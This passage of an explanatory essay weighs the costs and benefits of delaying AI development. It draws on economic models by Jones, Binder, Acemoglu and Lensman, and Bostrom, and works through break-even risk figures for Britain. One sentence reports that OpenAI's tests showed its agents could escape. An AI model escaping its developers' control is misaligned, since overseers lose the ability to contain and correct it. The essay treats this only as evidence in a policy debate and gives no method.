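For γ of 2 or 3, moving from fast growth to infinite income hardly changes the answer, but longer lives change it greatly. Jones explains that longer lives and extinction are "in the same units", so the limit on how much income can benefit people does not apply. Medicine therefore matters much more than productivity in the delay debate. A forecast that AI will double the human lifespan could justify accepting a large risk of extinction, while a forecast of more efficient offices justifies little.

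Giving more weight to the future lowers the acceptable risk to 3.1 per cent for γ of 2 and 0.9 per cent for γ of 3 if AI brings infinite income but no medical gains. If AI also halves the death rate, the same change raises the acceptable risk to 91 per cent for both values of γ. This increase seems to contradict *Astronomical Waste*, where concern for the future always favoured safety. The results differ because Jones compares using AI with never using it, while Bostrom assumed that a civilisation which waited would still get the benefits eventually. Jones's comparison would be the relevant one if a pause became a permanent ban.

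Jones says his annual risks of 1 and 2 per cent are "completely made up". He also leaves out the possibility that waiting makes AI safer, and notes that it may be best to delay until the risk stops falling. Houlden (2024) extended Jones's model in *‘The AI Dilemma’* and added the option of a pause. In August 2025 Houlden corrected an error that had made the code settle on answers that were better than similar ones but not the best overall. With the corrected code, pausing was the best option in some cases. Policymakers shouldn't rely on a single run of one model, since a coding error can change the result.

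While humanity waits, it could suffer a nuclear war or an engineered pandemic that a well-behaved superintelligence would have prevented. In *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, Binder (2021) weighed these background dangers against the one-off risk from AI. In that model, people should stop waiting once safety improves no faster than the other dangers build up. Binder was surprised by how easily it could be rational for humanity to accept a risk of a few per cent, but called any such estimate very speculative.

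### When an industry can't switch back

Bostrom and Jones mostly treat AI as something humanity deploys all at once, but hospitals and accountancy firms adopt it separately. In *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, Acemoglu and Lensman (2024) model industries that each choose when to switch from an old technology to a new one. The new technology improves faster but may turn out to have seriously harmful uses. If it does, some of the industries that have adopted it will be unable to go back. Their example is schools, which might be unable to remove chatbots even after learning that pupils were worse off.

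In their worked example, the chance that such a disaster is coming starts at 20 per cent. If one is coming, it arrives after 20 years on average, and half of the industries using the technology then cannot stop using it. The damage is between one and five times what an industry produces with the technology. Each year without a disaster is slight evidence that the technology is safe, so the chance falls to about 13 per cent after ten such years and about 8 per cent after 20.

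The best plan is for the industries that could do the least damage to adopt first, and for the rest to follow as confidence grows. Full adoption should take about 40 years if the new technology raises annual output growth from 2 per cent to 2.6 per cent, and almost 60 years if it raises growth to 3.8 per cent.

Surprisingly, in Acemoglu and Lensman's model a better technology should spread more slowly, though only if its potential harm is large. They assume harm grows with capability, so a more powerful technology does more damage when it goes wrong. Fast growth also puts most of the benefits far in the future, so a short delay loses only a small part of the total. Where an industry's damages would be smaller than its output, faster growth is a reason to adopt sooner.

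In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, waiting leaves fewer industries trapped if a disaster comes, but unlike in the break-even rule, it doesn't make a disaster less likely. This is a reason to delay adoption itself, even for a hospital whose purchases don't influence what OpenAI builds next. Their disasters are things like mass unemployment, cyberattacks and disinformation that damages democracy. If humanity went extinct, it wouldn't matter which industries had adopted AI, so the model supports caution about lesser harms more than about existential risk.

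A hospital can drop its AI scan reader next week if it still employs people who can read scans. If it stops training them, it may be unable to drop the reader in ten years. Paying to keep those skills could be much cheaper than waiting 40 years to adopt the reader, and it would protect patients against the same danger.

Firms left to themselves adopt AI too fast in this model, because they bear only part of the damage they might cause. Acemoglu and Lensman suggest taxes that vary by industry, or a temporary ban on AI in the most dangerous industries while others go ahead. They regard the EU's high-risk categories as a step in this direction. British firms have adopted AI far faster than would be best in Acemoglu and Lensman's example, though many barely use it and could stop quickly. Acemoglu and Lensman also warn that the numbers they put into the model are hugely uncertain.

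### Guesses, vast stakes and rivals

All of these results depend on probabilities that nobody knows how to measure. The break-even rule helps because it requires only a judgement about whether the delay would cut the risk by more than a certain amount. People who agree on every economic figure can still disagree about the policy, because they start from different estimates of the risk. Someone who puts the chance of extinction at 10 per cent, as Geoffrey Hinton did in September 2026, needs to believe that a year's delay would remove about 3 per cent of that risk to favour it. Someone who puts the chance at 0.1 per cent should reject the delay even if it would remove the risk completely.

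A high estimate of the risk doesn't by itself justify waiting. If researchers made no progress during a year's delay, the danger would be the same at the end of it. The calculation requires an estimate of how much the delay would change the chance of extinction. Such estimates are rare, although estimates of the chance itself are common.

Another objection is that tiny chances of vast losses can outweigh every other consideration. If future generations count as they do in *Astronomical Waste*, a one-in-a-billion cut in risk justifies delaying every benefit of AI by a year. Campaigners could claim a cut that small for almost any policy, and their opponents could claim it for the opposite policy. A pause might lower the risk by one in a billion by giving researchers time, or raise it by as much because developers hurry to catch up afterwards. The size of the future is no guide to which is more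 likely. The British calculation avoids this problem because it counts only living people and depends on a chance of 1 in 360, which is larger than many of the risks that people insure against.

Rivals are a more serious problem for Britain. If it alone gave up a year of AI, it could lose £380 billion and remove almost none of the risk, because American and Chinese developers would carry on. The case for delay is stronger if others might follow. If there is a one in four chance that they would, and the delay is useless otherwise, Britain would break even if a joint delay cut the risk by about 1.1 percentage points.

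A badly designed pause could also raise the risk. Bostrom lists many ways this could happen, including the following:

- Work moves to less careful developers or into secret military programmes.
- Chips and algorithms keep improving, so that progress is explosive when the pause ends.
- The pause comes too early and looks pointless, and people refuse to pause again when it would help.
- A temporary halt hardens into a permanent ban.

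He finds it less risky for a leading developer to use up its lead on extra precautions, since that pause ends by itself when a competitor catches up. Anthropic's six-week training delay in late 2026 was roughly this kind of pause. But a lead of a few months isn't enough for a delay of several years, so any delay longer than the lead requires an agreement.

Binder adds that rivals who care mainly about their own survival should accept even larger risks than humanity as a whole should, so spreading safety techniques may not always reduce the danger. A developer who would not launch at a 30 per cent risk might launch once better techniques had reduced it to 10 per cent.

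Finally, people may have to use AI to learn what is wrong with it. Acemoglu and Lensman assume that society learns at the same rate however many industries adopt the technology, but they acknowledge that early adoption might speed up learning. In that case, they propose trying it in a few industries first. A hospital trial, for example, can reveal that an AI scan reader misses tumours in some groups of patients, which waiting alone would not show.

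This objection is weaker for the dangers that prompt arguments about extinction. OpenAI's tests showed that its agents could escape, even though no hospital or accountancy firm had adopted them. Neither slowing adoption nor banning the building of the agents would have taught the company anything.

### Adopting today's models and slowing the next

Society can partly avoid the trade-off between the benefits of AI and protection from it, on which much of this argument depends. A government could encourage hospitals and firms to use existing models while slowing the training or release of more capable ones. Most of the existential risk would come from the later models, but existing ones might provide a good part of the economic benefit.

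The committee doesn't say how much of its £38 billion depends on future models. If existing models could deliver half of it, delaying future models by a year would cost £190 billion, and the break-even cut in risk would fall to 0.14 percentage points. If existing models could deliver four fifths, the break-even cut would fall to about 0.06 percentage points.

Firms could clearly make more use of existing models, since even executives whose firms have AI spend very little of the week using it. An accountancy firm that has not yet worked out how to use last year's model loses little if next year's is delayed. It might even adopt AI sooner, because it would no longer have a reason to wait for the next version.

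If existing AI improved medicine, people would lose less by waiting for superintelligence. Bostrom imagines people becoming confident that, even without superintelligence, ageing will do 90 per cent less damage within five years. Most people alive now could then expect to be alive in 50 years, so it might make sense to delay the launch until then, when researchers could have made the risk very low. He thinks less advanced AI could produce such a breakthrough. In that case, fast adoption in medicine and slow development at the frontier would support each other.

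The argument fails if adoption pays for development. When more firms subscribe to Claude or ChatGPT, Anthropic and OpenAI have more to spend on training new models and can raise money from investors more easily. A campaign to get every British office using AI could therefore speed up the development of later models. To prevent this, governments would need to limit development directly, through conditions on training or release, so that the extra revenue went to serving customers or to safety research. Investors who had been paying for future growth might then withdraw, and developers might have to charge customers more.

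It also fails for people whose hopes rest on later models. A scan reader may find a woman's tumour earlier, but it won't cure a cancer that has no treatment. If the next model would have led to a cure, a year's delay could kill her, and an accountancy firm's use of the old model wouldn't help her. Suppose, in line with Amodei's hopes for medicine, that the next generation of models would halve deaths in Britain, and that a delay postponed this by a year. About 325,000 more people would die, which adds £650 billion to the cost. To justify that and the whole £380 billion of lost output, the delay would have to cut the risk of extinction by about 0.76 percentage points, which is nearly three times the original figure but still small beside the 10 per cent that Hinton considers reasonable.

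This compromise may least satisfy people who fear the slow loss of human influence that *Gradual Disempowerment* describes, because existing models might already be capable enough to begin it. They could welcome AI that reads medical scans but leaves doctors in charge, but they would want to slow the use of AI wherever it makes people unnecessary, even if nobody trained another frontier model.
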